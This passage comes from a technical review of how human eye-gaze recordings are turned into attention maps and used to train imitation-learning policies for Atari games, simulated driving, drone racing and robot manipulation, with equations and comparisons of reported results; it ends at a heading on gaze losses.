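Ishida and colleagues also told participants to look at the object while picking and at the destination while placing. This raised the ratio in both groups, but it also increased the workload in the group that used headsets. The instruction is a simple way to get gaze that directs a network to the right part of the image. But people who follow it are labelling the image, and their gaze reflects the experimenter's view of what matters in the task.

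## Turning gaze recordings into attention maps, and predicting them

An eye tracker produces a stream of coordinates, but a network that works on images needs its input as a grid. Researchers therefore convert the coordinates into a gaze map, a grid of weights that are high where the person looked. Many then train a gaze predictor, a network that estimates the map from the images alone, so that the finished policy can run without an eye tracker. Unlike a recorded map, a predicted map can only reflect information already in the images.

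### Cleaning the recording

The first step is calibration, in which the person looks at a few known points on the screen and the tracker's software works out how eye position corresponds to screen position. For GazeAct, Pani and colleagues used five points and repeated the calibration for each participant's shift. Atari-HEAD's average error of 0.40 degrees amounts to about 0.8 by 1.2 pixels in the 84 by 84 image that game-playing networks usually receive, where a missile may be only a pixel or two wide.

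The next step is to match gaze samples to video frames. GazeAct uses one electrical pulse to start the eye tracker and the robot's log together, and a second to stop them. It uses synchronised clocks to assign each of the 300 gaze samples per second to the nearest camera frame. Small timing errors matter because fixations are short. If the clocks were 100 milliseconds apart, a third of the samples from a 300-millisecond fixation would be assigned to frames from the fixation before or after it.

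The stream also contains blinks and saccades, during which the person takes in little or nothing. They make up 27% of the data in DR(eye)VE, the on-road driving dataset, and 18% in MAAD, another driving dataset, according to *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* (2024). Researchers usually find saccades by speed, since the eye moves much faster during a saccade than during a fixation. This works well at 1,000 samples a second, but at 30, the rate of the GAZEMANI robot data, a saccade may fall entirely between two samples.

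Several imitation-learning projects skip this classification. Zhou and colleagues smooth the GAZEMANI gaze path with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a forecast from the earlier ones. Pani and colleagues average the whole gaze stream, including rapid shifts, over a short window. In an earlier Atari project that introduced the AGIL method, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) dropped the 5.04% of frames that had no usable gaze because of blinks, looks away from the screen or tracker errors.

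### Placing a Gaussian on each point

A single gaze point would mark one pixel, which is too precise. The standard remedy is to centre a Gaussian, a smooth bell-shaped blob, on the gaze point $(g_x, g_y)$:

$$H(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-g_x)^2}{2\sigma_x^2} - \frac{(y-g_y)^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)$$

The standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ set the width of the blob, and a common choice is one degree of visual angle. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) explain in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that this value is used because it roughly matches the size of the fovea and allows for measurement error.

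In Atari-HEAD, the screen spans 44.6 by 28.5 degrees. Resizing it to 84 by 84 pixels gives $84/44.6 \approx 1.9$ pixels per degree horizontally and $84/28.5 \approx 2.9$ vertically, so a Gaussian blob that is round on the screen, with a standard deviation of one degree, becomes a tall ellipse in the image. About 86% of its weight lies within two standard deviations of the centre, an area of roughly 70 of the 7,056 pixels, so a gaze map made from one fixation highlights about 1% of the image.

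Other projects use much wider blobs. GABRIL's Atari experiments use a standard deviation of 15. If the unit is a pixel of the 84 by 84 image, that is five to eight times the width of the Atari-HEAD blob, and the map marks a region of the screen rather than an object. Zhou and colleagues chose the width by training predictors on blobs with standard deviations of 4, 8, 16 and 24 cells in a 224 by 224 grid. A standard deviation of 16 gave the smallest average error, though the averages ranged only from 96.8 to 103.3 pixels in the original 2,160-pixel image.

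Vision-language-action (VLA) models need one more step because they divide an image into patches. Pani and colleagues sum the gaze map inside each patch and divide by the total to get each patch's share of the gaze.

### Combining gaze from neighbouring frames

One frame's gaze shows one place, although the person may be keeping track of several. For this reason, Banayeeanzade and colleagues combine the gaze from frame $i$ with gaze from up to $k$ frames before and after it:

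$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}],\; \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian centred on the gaze point from frame $i+j$, and $I$ makes it equally wide in both directions. The parameter $\gamma$ is the standard deviation for the current frame, $\alpha$ reduces the weight of more distant frames, and $\beta$ widens their Gaussians. The researchers then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

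For Atari, $\alpha$ is 0.7 and $\beta$ is 0.99. The current frame has a weight of 1, and the frames one, two, three and four steps away have weights of 0.7, 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24. The blobs widen only from 15 to about 15.5 at three steps away. With a long window, the weights add up to about 5.7, so the current frame contributes less than a fifth of the total and future frames about 41%.

The sum also suppresses saccades without having to detect them. Suppose the tracker records one frame during a saccade, between two fixations of six frames each. In the map for that frame, the saccade point has a weight of 1, while the blobs at each fixation add up to about 2.1. The saccade point has even less weight in the maps for surrounding frames.

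Banayeeanzade and colleagues include past gaze in the maps because people remember what they have just looked at, and future gaze because the eyes are likely to land on objects that are about to matter. Future gaze is available only in training, because the researchers build the maps after the episode is over. GABRIL's policy also has no eye tracker when it plays the game.

Another, less obvious reason to keep future gaze out of a policy's input is that it can reveal the action the policy is supposed to predict. Where a player looks in 200 milliseconds depends partly on what they do now. For example, a player who steers a submarine left will often look left afterwards, and the pooled map includes that later gaze. A policy trained with this map as an input could come to rely on it, as a confused driving policy relies on the brake light. GABRIL avoids the problem by using the map only as a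 target in its gaze loss.

Pooling can also mark the wrong place when things move, because a blob from three frames ago shows where an object was, and the object may have gone. *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019) describes a simulator study that pools 25 gaze points from a one-second window, half of it after the current frame, and takes the highest value at each pixel. The simulator stores each gaze point as a position in the three-dimensional scene, so an earlier look at a parked car can be put in the right place in the current image even though the driver's car has moved.

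### Moving a gaze point to another camera

Sometimes the map has to go on an image that the person was not looking at. For DR(eye)VE, the researchers projected gaze from the camera on the driver's glasses to the roof camera with a homography, a transformation that is exact only if the scene is flat or the two cameras are in the same place. They then smoothed the result in space and time, as *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver* (2016) describes. Some gaze points have no correct position in the new image. *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention* reports that 3% of DR(eye)VE fixations were on the inside of the car, which the roof camera cannot see.

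GazeAct's operators watched one of three robot cameras at a time, but the policy uses all three. Pani and colleagues first photograph a chessboard with the cameras to work out each one's optical properties, described by a matrix $K$, and its position relative to the robot. Suppose the operator looks at pixel $(u,v)$ in the source camera $s$, and the depth measurement there is $d$. The corresponding point in space, $X$, and its position $(u',v')$ in the target camera $t$ are

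$$X = d\,K_s^{-1}\,(u,v,1)^\top, \qquad (u',v',1)^\top \sim K_t\,(R X + \tau)$$

where $R$ and $\tau$ are the rotation and shift between the cameras, and $\sim$ means equal after dividing by the third coordinate. This calculation depends heavily on $d$. If the operator looks at the rim of a cup and the depth reading comes from the table behind it, the transferred point will land on the table.

To correct such errors, the researchers search the area around the calculated point with LightGlue, a program that finds matching visual details in two images. This reduces the average error from 2.57 patches to 1.36. If the policy divides each image into 16 by 16 patches, like the related policy in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the remaining error is about 8.5% of the image's width. That is accurate enough to indicate an object but often too coarse to indicate its handle.

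The transfer fails for roughly one in four wrist-camera targets, and the method then uses the centre of the image instead. The centre is a poor substitute for gaze, though it is a reasonable guess for a camera that points at whatever the gripper is approaching. Pani and colleagues' policies did worse on average with central targets alone than with no gaze targets. The dataset keeps the original gaze points, so other researchers can redo the transfer with a better method.

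### Predicting gaze from game frames

Zhang, Liu and colleagues give three reasons in AGIL to train a policy with predicted gaze instead of recorded gaze. Human gaze isn't available when the program plays by itself, and recorded gaze is noisy. A predicted map can also have several peaks when a player is dividing attention among several objects, while a recorded point marks only one place.

Zhang and colleagues trained a gaze predictor on Atari-HEAD that takes four consecutive greyscale frames, because one frame does not show which way a bullet is flying. Three convolutional layers turn the frames into a coarse grid of visual features, and three deconvolutional layers expand this grid into a full-sized map of where the player is likely to look. The researchers trained a separate network for each game on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They advise splitting the data before shuffling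 it, because otherwise almost identical neighbouring frames would end up in both the training and test sets.

They scored the predictions with four standard measures. Let $P$ be the predicted map and $Q$ the recorded one, and let $i$ index the pixels.

- **Area under the ROC curve (AUC)** is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a place the person looked at than to a random other place. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.
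- **Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS)** is the average predicted value at the gaze points, in standard deviations above the map's mean. Guessing scores 0.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL)** is roughly $\sum_i Q_i \log (Q_i/P_i)$, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. Lower is better. It heavily penalises a map with values near zero where the person did look, and the researchers also used it as the training loss.
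- **Correlation coefficient (CC)** is the ordinary correlation between the pixel values of the two maps. It treats misses and false alarms equally.

The baselines were a classic saliency model, which marks places that stand out in brightness or orientation, and optical flow, which marks movement. The results below are averages of the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for each of the 20 games.

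| Predictor | AUC | NSS | KL | CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze network | 0.971 | 6.55 | 1.32 | 0.58 |
| Optical flow | 0.694 | 1.32 | 11.14 | 0.14 |
| Saliency model | 0.498 | −0.07 | 4.38 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.500 | 0.00 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

The saliency model is no better than guessing, so players evidently do not just look at whatever stands out. Its KL score looks better than the random map's, but a completely uniform map would score about 4.3 against a single one-degree blob. Optical flow does better than chance on three measures but very poorly on KL, because it assigns zero to anything stationary, and players often look at stationary things.

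The network's AUC of 0.971 is less impressive than it seems. Most of an Atari screen is empty, and a map that evenly highlighted the tenth of the screen containing the player's gaze would already score 0.95. The comparison also lacks a baseline that ignores the current image and always predicts the game's average gaze map. Such baselines can be strong. Bylinskii and colleagues found that a fixed central blob had an AUC of 0.78 on freely viewed photographs, and a fixed blob also matched much of the driving gaze that Liu and colleagues recorded. Bylinskii and colleagues also describe information gain, which measures only the improvement over such a fixed map.

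In the AGIL experiments, adding optical flow to the game frames improved gaze predictions slightly in most games and clearly in Venture, where the monsters' speed matters. Adding the saliency map did not help overall. Fifteen minutes of recorded play was enough for an AUC above 0.94 in seven of the eight games. The predictions were partly specific to the player. A network trained on one player had an average correlation of 0.478 with that player's gaze on new data, compared with 0.387 for another player's gaze.

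### Newer predictors

Zhou and colleagues' 2026 predictor starts from CLIP, a pair of networks already trained to match images with text. They keep CLIP's weights fixed and train about 2.9 million additional parameters. The predictor receives three frames from the robot's head camera and the verbal instruction. CLIP divides each frame into 196 patches and computes features for each patch. The added layers relate these features to the words of the instruction, then combine the three frames and expand the result into a 224 by 224 map. Because the instruction is an input, the predictor can highlight red bowls in one trial and yellow bowls in the next, even if the scene is the same.

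On new recordings, the predicted point was off by an average of about 10 pixels in a 224-pixel image. The error ranged from about 6 pixels for the towel to about 17 for the rolling ball. The predictor is fast enough to use with the policy, taking 3.8 milliseconds per frame compared with about 70 for one policy step.

A gaze predictor can be trained without gaze recordings from the task it is used on. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* adds synthetic gaze to existing robot datasets using a network trained on people's first-person videos. It is an open question whether such a network predicts gaze accurately when the images show grippers instead of human hands, and this is hard to check without eye tracking on the task.

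Gaze varies even when the same person watches the same scene twice, so no predictor can be perfect. *GazeFlow* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) therefore generates whole gaze paths instead of a separate map for each frame. Its network turns random noise into a plausible path through a 64-frame clip, and repeating this 50 times shows the range of paths a person's gaze might have taken. For each frame, the network also uses later frames, since what people do next often reveals what they were looking for, so in this form it is better suited to labelling recordings than to controlling a robot.

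### What a predicted map can add

Let $O$ be everything the policy receives, such as the current images and the instruction. Suppose a predictor with trained weights $\theta$ computes a map from the same inputs, $\hat G = f_\theta(O)$. Then for any quantity $Y$, such as the right action or the demonstrator's reward,

$$P(Y \mid O, \hat G) = P(Y \mid O)$$

This holds because anyone who has $O$ and the predictor can compute $\hat G$, so $\hat G$ adds no information to $O$. It also holds for a predictor that samples at random, like GazeFlow, because the random noise is independent of $Y$. Similarly, in reward inference, $P(R \mid T, \hat G) = P(R \mid T)$ if the trajectory $T$ includes the images and instructions that the predictor uses.

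The argument requires that the policy and the gaze predictor have the same inputs, and often they do not. The AGIL policy receives one frame, while its gaze predictor receives four. A single frame of Breakout does not show whether the ball is rising or falling, but a gaze map predicted from four frames may reveal the direction. Part of any improvement could then come from motion information, which the researchers could also have supplied by giving the policy four frames.

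Even with identical inputs, a predicted map can help a great deal. A real network has limited data and capacity, so it may miss something visible in the image. In the brake-light example, the image shows both the pedestrian and the dashboard light. The predictor adds no new facts about the scene, but it emphasises the pedestrian because it learned from people who looked at pedestrians. Any benefit from human gaze thus reaches the policy through the weights $\theta$, which were fixed in training. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) classes gaze used in this way as privileged information, meaning information available in training but not at run time.

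A cue computed from the images can help even without human gaze data. In Zhou and colleagues' ball-catching task, the robot succeeded in 14% of attempts with no cue and 38% with a crosshair at the ball's future position, which a simple program extrapolated from the video. With predicted gaze it succeeded in 52%, so the human data may have added something, but much of the gain is possible without them.

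For learning about the reward, prediction has a cost. A predictor trained on many people learns the average of what they do:

$$P(G \mid O) = \sum_r P(G \mid O, r)\,P(r \mid O)$$

The sum runs over the rewards $r$ that the demonstrators might have had. In the invented ladle figures, the chance of looking longer at the plate was 80% for people who cared about the plate and 30% for people who cared about the bowl. If each case is equally common and the predictor isn't given the instruction, its best estimate of that chance is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 55\%$, whoever is demonstrating. A recording of one person looking longer at the plate would raise the probability that the plate mattered to them from 50% to 73%, while the predicted map leaves it at 50%.

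Giving the predictor the instruction would sharpen its map, but the instruction already states the goal. Training the predictor on one person's gaze is more promising because it could then learn some of that person's priorities. The gap between 0.478 and 0.387 in the AGIL experiments shows that it does learn something personal, though this might just be a habit of looking slightly ahead of the ball. To find out what a particular demonstrator wanted, a learner has to use that person's recorded gaze at some point, including the parts that a predictor would treat as noise.

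## Game and driving policies that use a gaze map while they act

The most direct way to use a gaze predictor is to run it alongside the policy and give the policy a new gaze map with every image. Most methods of this kind for games and driving date from 2018 to 2022. The idea is still in use, for example in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 robot policies, which act on an image with a crosshair drawn at the predicted gaze point.

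### AGIL's two pathways

AGIL stands for attention-guided imitation learning. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,335 minutes of play by three amateurs in eight Atari games, with the same pauses as in Atari-HEAD. The gaze predictor estimates a map $\hat G$, and the program multiplies the game frame $I$ by this map, pixel by pixel. One set of convolutional layers, $f$, processes the original frame, and a second set, $h$, processes the masked one. The policy averages the two outputs:

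$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(I) + h(I \odot \hat G)\big]$$

The remaining layers use $z$ to calculate a probability for each of 18 joystick actions. Suppose an enemy's pixels have a brightness of 200. If the map's value there is 0.9, the enemy enters the second pathway with a brightness of 180. If the value is 0.05, the brightness is 10, almost black. The first pathway receives the full 200 either way. Zhang and colleagues kept this pathway because people remember what they have already looked at, so a masked frame leaves out some of what the player knew.

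They also tried a version that uses recorded gaze to replace the masked frame with a simulation of the player's retinal image, sharp at the gaze point and increasingly blurred further out. The table compares both versions with plain BC. Zhang and colleagues report the scores, averaged over 100 games, only for BC and AGIL.

| Game | Action accuracy, BC | Accuracy, recorded gaze | Accuracy, AGIL | Score, BC | Score, AGIL | Gain in score |
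|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81.5% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 1.6 | 19.9 | 1,143.8% |
| Freeway | 96.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 29.6 | 30.6 | 3.4% |
| Enduro | 60.6% | 60.5% | 61.9% | 239.8 | 295.7 | 23.3% |
| Riverraid | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.5% | 2,419.7 | 3,338.5 | 38.0% |
| Seaquest | 46.0% | 51.4% | 61.6% | 252.2 | 788.9 | 212.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.6% | 65.1% | 70.6% | 1,069.9 | 1,755.1 | 64.0% |
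| Centipede | 61.9% | 64.8% | 67.0% | 5,543.0 | 9,515.4 | 71.7% |
| Venture | 46.7% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 363.0 | 468.0 | 28.9% |

The average gain is 198%, but Breakout accounts for most of it, and the median is about 51%. Freeway had little room for improvement because its maximum score is 34. In other games, the policies still scored far below the people they imitated. The best human score was 508 in Breakout and 201,130 in Seaquest.

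The Breakout result looks suspicious because accuracy rose by less than five percentage points while the score rose twelvefold. Much of the gain may come from motion information in the gaze predictor's four input frames, which the plain policy lacked. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues later retested AGIL on their own recordings, with the number of input frames tuned for each method, its average gain over BC was only 3.5%.

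Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for AGIL's success: the map highlights relevant features that may occupy only a few pixels, and gaze identifies the goal of the current action. In Seaquest, for example, the player's submarine may have one enemy to its left and an identical one above it. The frame alone does not show which enemy the player has chosen, but a player looking at the left one will probably move left.

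The second explanation would be more interesting, because gaze would then carry information about the player's intentions that the image lacks. But it fits recorded gaze much better than the predicted maps that AGIL uses, since a predictor can identify the chosen enemy only if the recent frames already show the choice. In Seaquest, the version with recorded gaze predicted 51.4% of the players' actions, compared with 61.6% for AGIL. If gaze helped mainly by revealing the player's private choice of target, one would expect recorded gaze to do better. The result favours feature selection, although the comparison isn't clean because blurring and masking change the image differently.

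*Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) objects that AGIL relies on games that can pause for the player. This limitation comes more from the original recordings than from the network, which needs only frames, actions and gaze. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained the network on continuous play. The 2021 paper also points out that AGIL has no pretrained visual features and so needs more data for robot tasks.

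### A switch that decides when to use gaze

Gaze is more useful at some moments than at others. In Breakout, where the player looks hardly matters while the ball is flying away from the paddle. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) therefore adds a learned switch, or gate.

Their network first turns four game frames into a set of features $X$. Further layers use these features to predict a gaze map, and the method keeps only the top tenth of the map's values. The gate calculates a number $h(X)$ from the same features and opens if the number is positive:

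$$c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(X) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The program multiplies the map by $c$ and passes the result, together with $X$, to the layers that choose the action. When the gate is closed, the map is blank and the policy uses only $X$. Unlike AGIL's second pathway, the program never darkens the image itself.

The researchers trained the network on six games from Atari-HEAD. The gate opened on about 37% of frames in Asterix, Breakout and Centipede, 27% in Ms. Pac-Man, 23% in Phoenix and 7% in Seaquest. In one Breakout sequence, it opened when the ball turned back towards the paddle and closed after the paddle hit it. The scores below are averages over 30 games. The random gate opened on half the frames in both training and play.

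| Game | BC | AGIL | Random gate | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 246.7 | 410.0 | 408.3 | 608.3 |
| Breakout | 1.76 | 7.26 | 3.40 | 7.13 |
| Centipede | 528 | 12,099 | 7,086 | 13,023 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 265 | 1,008 | 542 | 1,258 |
| Phoenix | 4,461 | 3,503 | 4,019 | 4,905 |
| Seaquest | 104.0 | 232.7 | 230.7 | 304.6 |

On average, the learned gate scored 25% higher than AGIL, which always uses gaze. It was clearly ahead in four games and tied in Breakout. Thammineni and colleagues also report a significant gain in Centipede, but their figures do not support this, because the difference is 924 points and the reported spread over 30 games implies a standard error of about 1,140.

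The learned gate beat the random one in every game, so its timing probably matters. But the random gate opened more often, so a fairer control would have opened at random on the same share of frames as the learned gate.

The comparison with BC is harder to interpret. The researchers describe a closed gate as equivalent to BC, but $X$ comes from layers they had already trained to predict gaze, so the gaze data influence the policy even when the gate is closed. This may help explain why the random gate outscored BC in five of the six games.

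The gated policy predicted the players' actions less accurately than AGIL in four games. In Breakout, its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 81.6% for AGIL and 80% for always choosing the most common action, yet it scored about as many points as AGIL. Many of its wrong predictions didn't affect the score, because the paddle's direction doesn't matter while the ball is moving upwards. This is a reason for caution about driving experiments, many of which measure only how closely a policy reproduces recorded controls.

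### Gaze maps as an input for driving

In *Visual Attention for Behavioral Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, Pal, Mohandoss and Mitra (2018) recorded people's gaze in the Deepdrive simulator and trained a gaze predictor on 28,000 images. They then multiplied each road image by its predicted gaze map and trained a policy on the result, without a second pathway for the original image. The policy's mean squared error in steering, throttle and brake was 0.01145, 16% lower than the 0.01369 of an identical network given the original images.

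They also trained a masking network without gaze data, penalising it for leaving pixels visible and for hiding anything a driving network needed. A policy trained on these masked images had an error of 0.034, about three times as high as with the gaze-based masks. Removing background is evidently not enough if the mask also removes something useful.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Gaze Model Improves Autonomous Driving*, added predicted gaze maps to separate networks for following the road and for overtaking. *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by the same group, describes the map as an additional, image-like input. Liu and colleagues report a significant improvement in environments not included in training. They suggest that the objects that matter for driving look much the same everywhere, while the background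 varies widely. A network that learns to rely on the road and the other cars should therefore cope better with unfamiliar scenery.

*Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* describes a more systematic comparison. Its researchers recorded 2.7 hours of gaze from people who drove in the CARLA simulator in virtual reality. They trained a gaze predictor on these recordings and tried several ways of giving its maps to a driving policy. A "hard" mask multiplies the image by the map, so that areas where the predictor expects no gaze turn black. A "soft" mask only dims them:

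$$I_{\text{soft}} = \lambda I + (1-\lambda)\, I \odot \hat G$$

If $\lambda$ were 0.3, the brightness of a pixel with a map value of zero would drop from 200 to 60. The researchers also tried a fixed mask made from the average gaze map, and a two-branch network modelled on AGIL. The table gives the errors in predicting the controls and the car's speed on 150,000 new frames, averaged over three training runs.

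| What the policy receives | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.0153 | 0.0143 |
| Image with the fixed average mask | 0.0385 | 0.0381 |
| Image with the hard mask | 0.0168 | 0.0146 |
| Image with the soft mask | 0.0162 | 0.0142 |
| Original and hard-masked images, in two branches | 0.0114 | 0.0125 |

Masking alone did not help, but the two-branch network reduced the mean absolute error by 25.5% and the mean squared error by 12.6%. The fixed mask and the hard mask hide similar amounts of the image, so the difference between their results is good evidence that the predictor finds the important parts of each scene. It is less clear that gaze explains the two-branch result, because the network has a second set of convolutional layers and the researchers did not train a control that received the original image in both branches. Saran, Zhang and colleagues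 made a similar criticism of AGIL.

The training images all came from one simulated town, and the test images came from that town and another. The results combine both towns, so there is no separate figure for the unfamiliar one. The test also did not require the policies to drive.

The driving data for this experiment came from an automated driver that has direct access to a map and to other road users' positions, and follows hand-written rules such as stopping at red lights. Human gaze cannot reveal this program's internal goals, so anything the gaze maps contributed to the policy must have come from helping it interpret the images or from some general effect of the architecture. The same is true of Pal and colleagues' experiment, where Deepdrive's path-following program supplied the driving data.

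The researchers also added an input to their gaze predictor that indicated whether the driver was following the lane, turning left, turning right or going straight on. They expected this to help because a driver about to turn left should spend more time checking for traffic on that side. Using it alongside the images raised the correlation with recorded gaze only from 0.761 to 0.763. The images may already show most turns, or turns may be too rare to affect the average much.

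### Gaze-modulated dropout

Chen and colleagues used the gaze map to modify dropout instead of giving it to the network as an extra image. They doubted that an extra image was the best way to use gaze, because most of a gaze map is close to zero and the network needs additional weights to process it. Ordinary dropout sets a random selection of the network's internal features to zero at each training step, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. In gaze-modulated dropout, features far from the gaze point are more likely to be dropped.

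Let $G(x,y)$ be the gaze map, resized to match the network's grid of features and scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $d$ is the highest drop probability, the probability of keeping the features at position $(x,y)$ is

$$K(x,y) = 1 - d\,\big(1 - G(x,y)\big)$$

For each position, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the features there if $K$ is larger than that number. The researchers used $d = 0.7$. In the following example, each of three positions has a feature with a value of 2, and the random number is 0.5 every time.

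| Position | Gaze map | Probability of keeping | Value in this training step | Value when driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the gaze point | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Some way off | 0.5 | 0.65 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Far away | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.6 |

Random dropping would make the steering erratic on the road, so the finished policy instead multiplies each feature by its probability of being kept, as in the last column. The policy therefore still needs a gaze map while it drives. This calculation is the same as the soft mask with $\lambda = 1 - d$, but applied to the network's features instead of the pixels. Soft masking produced no clear gain in the CARLA experiment, so the random dropping in training may be an important part of the method.

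Chen and colleagues tested gaze-modulated dropout on five tracks in TORCS, a highway-driving simulator. They trained the policies on about 40,000 images from two of the tracks, and the gaze predictor on about 3,500 images from the same two. On those tracks, steering errors were around three degrees with both gaze-modulated and ordinary dropout. On the three new tracks, gaze-modulated dropout had a 23.5% lower error than ordinary dropout when it used predicted gaze maps, and a 28.3% lower error when it used recorded gaze.

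The small advantage of recorded gaze over predicted gaze could come from the predictor's mistakes. It could also come from drivers looking where they are about to steer. Their gaze would then help predict the next steering command, but not necessarily what they want.

The researchers also tried a fixed Gaussian blob in the centre of the image, because drivers mostly look there. Both kinds of gaze map did better than the blob on the new tracks, which is evidence that the position of the gaze matters and that the benefit does not come only from dropping features around the edges. However, the researchers chose the drop probability for each method by its average error over all five tracks, including the test tracks, so the reported errors may be somewhat optimistic.

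This experiment, unlike the CARLA one, included driving on unfamiliar tracks in the simulator. Each attempt covered 2 km, and a person chose between the networks for following and overtaking. Infractions included collisions and leaving the lane, and after each one a person steered the car back onto the road.

| Measure | Ordinary dropout | Gaze-modulated dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Successful overtaking | 67.6% | 88.9% |
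| Distance before the first infraction, with other cars | 0.28 km | 0.55 km |
| Distance before the first infraction, empty road | 0.50 km | 0.57 km |
| Distance between infractions, with other cars | 0.40 km | 0.61 km |
| Distance between infractions, empty road | 0.48 km | 0.79 km |

Averaged over the two traffic conditions, the distance between infractions rose by 58.5%. The improvement before the first infraction was much greater with other cars on the road, which fits the idea that gaze helps a network find objects that matter. The better policy still needed rescuing more than once per kilometre. The driving test did not include the fixed blob. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' later re-test on Atari games, gaze-modulated dropout improved on BC by an average of 9.6%.

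### Using gaze to choose visual detail

Another approach uses gaze to choose which parts of an image the policy receives at high resolution. In *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention*, Xia, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained such a model on 5,588 real dashboard-camera videos to predict the car's speed one second later. The model receives the whole view at 72 by 128 pixels. A gaze predictor uses this coarse image to choose two places, and the model also receives sharp patches from those places in the original 720 by 1,280 image.

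The average error was 9.6 km/h without the patches and 9.4 km/h with patches from the centre. Patches at the two highest points of the gaze map reduced it to 9.1 km/h, and choosing the places at random in proportion to their predicted share of gaze reduced it to 8.5 km/h. The two highest points tended to stay in the same place, so their patches overlapped by 92% from one frame to the next, compared with 32% for patches chosen in proportion to gaze. Covering more of the scene over time evidently helped, as long as the model followed the gaze map. Completely random patches raised the error to 11.2 km/h.

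Xia and colleagues also built a model without patches that used the same amount of computation for a sharper view of the whole scene. The gaze-guided model did better on every length of video except two-second clips, where the two tied. Its advantage was significantly larger when the driver had to react to pedestrians. The gaze data came from people watching BDD-A's videos, so this experiment too is about finding relevant objects rather than the original driver's reasons.

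In *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents*, Pfeiffer, Wengeler and colleagues (2022) applied gaze to a faster task. They trained a gaze predictor on recordings of 18 pilots in a drone-racing simulator. Their controller uses the predictor's internal features instead of the camera image, along with the drone's motion and a reference path flown by a human pilot. They trained it to imitate the commands of an automated controller that had access to the drone's exact position.

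On the reference paths from training, the drone completed the course in 88% of 180 attempts with the gaze-based controller, compared with 61% with a controller that received raw images. On new paths around the same course, the rates were 72% and 39%. A third controller, which tracked distinctive points in the image without using gaze, succeeded in 55% of attempts on the training paths and 58% on the new ones.

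These are large gains, but gaze is not the only difference. The gaze features consist of 475 numbers per image, while a raw image has 360,000. The predictor also started from a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. A controller that used this network without gaze training would have shown how much the pilots' eye movements added.

### Errors and omissions in the map

Mistakes in a predicted gaze map can affect the policy that uses it. Suppose a child steps off the kerb and the predictor gives the child a value of 0.05. A hard mask reduces the child's brightness to 5% of the original, whereas gaze-modulated dropout with $d = 0.7$ keeps the features at about a third of their strength. In AGIL, the child remains fully visible in the first pathway, but the second pathway contributes almost nothing about the child to the average. Xia and colleagues' result with random patches shows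 that a poor choice of location can be worse than no guidance, and Ishida and colleagues found the same with some kinds of gaze in robot manipulation.

Predictors also become less accurate in unfamiliar places. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between predicted and recorded maps was slightly lower on new tracks (0.81 to 0.85) than on the training tracks (0.86 and 0.87). Prediction may be harder when the car has drifted out of its lane, because a careful demonstrator rarely sees that view. Chen and colleagues added examples of recovery from drift to the policy's training data, but a gaze predictor would need gaze data from similar situations to be reliable there.

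Training a policy with recorded gaze and running it with predicted gaze creates a further mismatch. Zhou and colleagues' robot policies, for instance, are trained with crosshairs at the operator's actual gaze point, so they aren't exposed to the predictor's errors until they run. AGIL uses predicted maps in both training and running, so its policy can learn to tolerate some of the errors.

Even a perfect map of the current gaze omits information that people act on. A driver may look at a cyclist and then at a green traffic light, and wait because she remembers the cyclist. If the mask shows only the light, the training data pair a green light with waiting, a misleading association that the original image did not force on the network. A narrow mask will also hide the edge of the lane, which a driver can follow with peripheral vision.

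This did little harm to the hard-masked policy in the CARLA experiment, whose mean absolute error was only about 10% higher than with the original images. Its gaze maps combined one second of gaze, so something the driver had looked at half a second earlier could still be visible. Other methods keep the rest of the scene in a separate pathway, at reduced strength or at low resolution.

These safeguards weaken the protection against causal confusion. In the brake-light example, AGIL's first pathway would still show the dashboard light at full brightness, and the policy could still rely on it. A gaze loss, such as the one Saran, Zhang and colleagues developed, instead acts on the network's internal attention during training, and the finished policy needs no gaze map.

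## Training losses that steer a network towards what the demonstrator saw

To use a gaze loss, researchers add a second term to the cloning loss during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{gaze}$$

The gaze term is large when the network's internal attention differs from the demonstrator's gaze, and $\lambda$ controls its influence. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. The finished policy receives only ordinary images, so the gaze data affects it only through those weights. A bad gaze map can still harm training, but it can't mask a pedestrian out of the policy's input while the car is driving.

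### The coverage-based gaze loss

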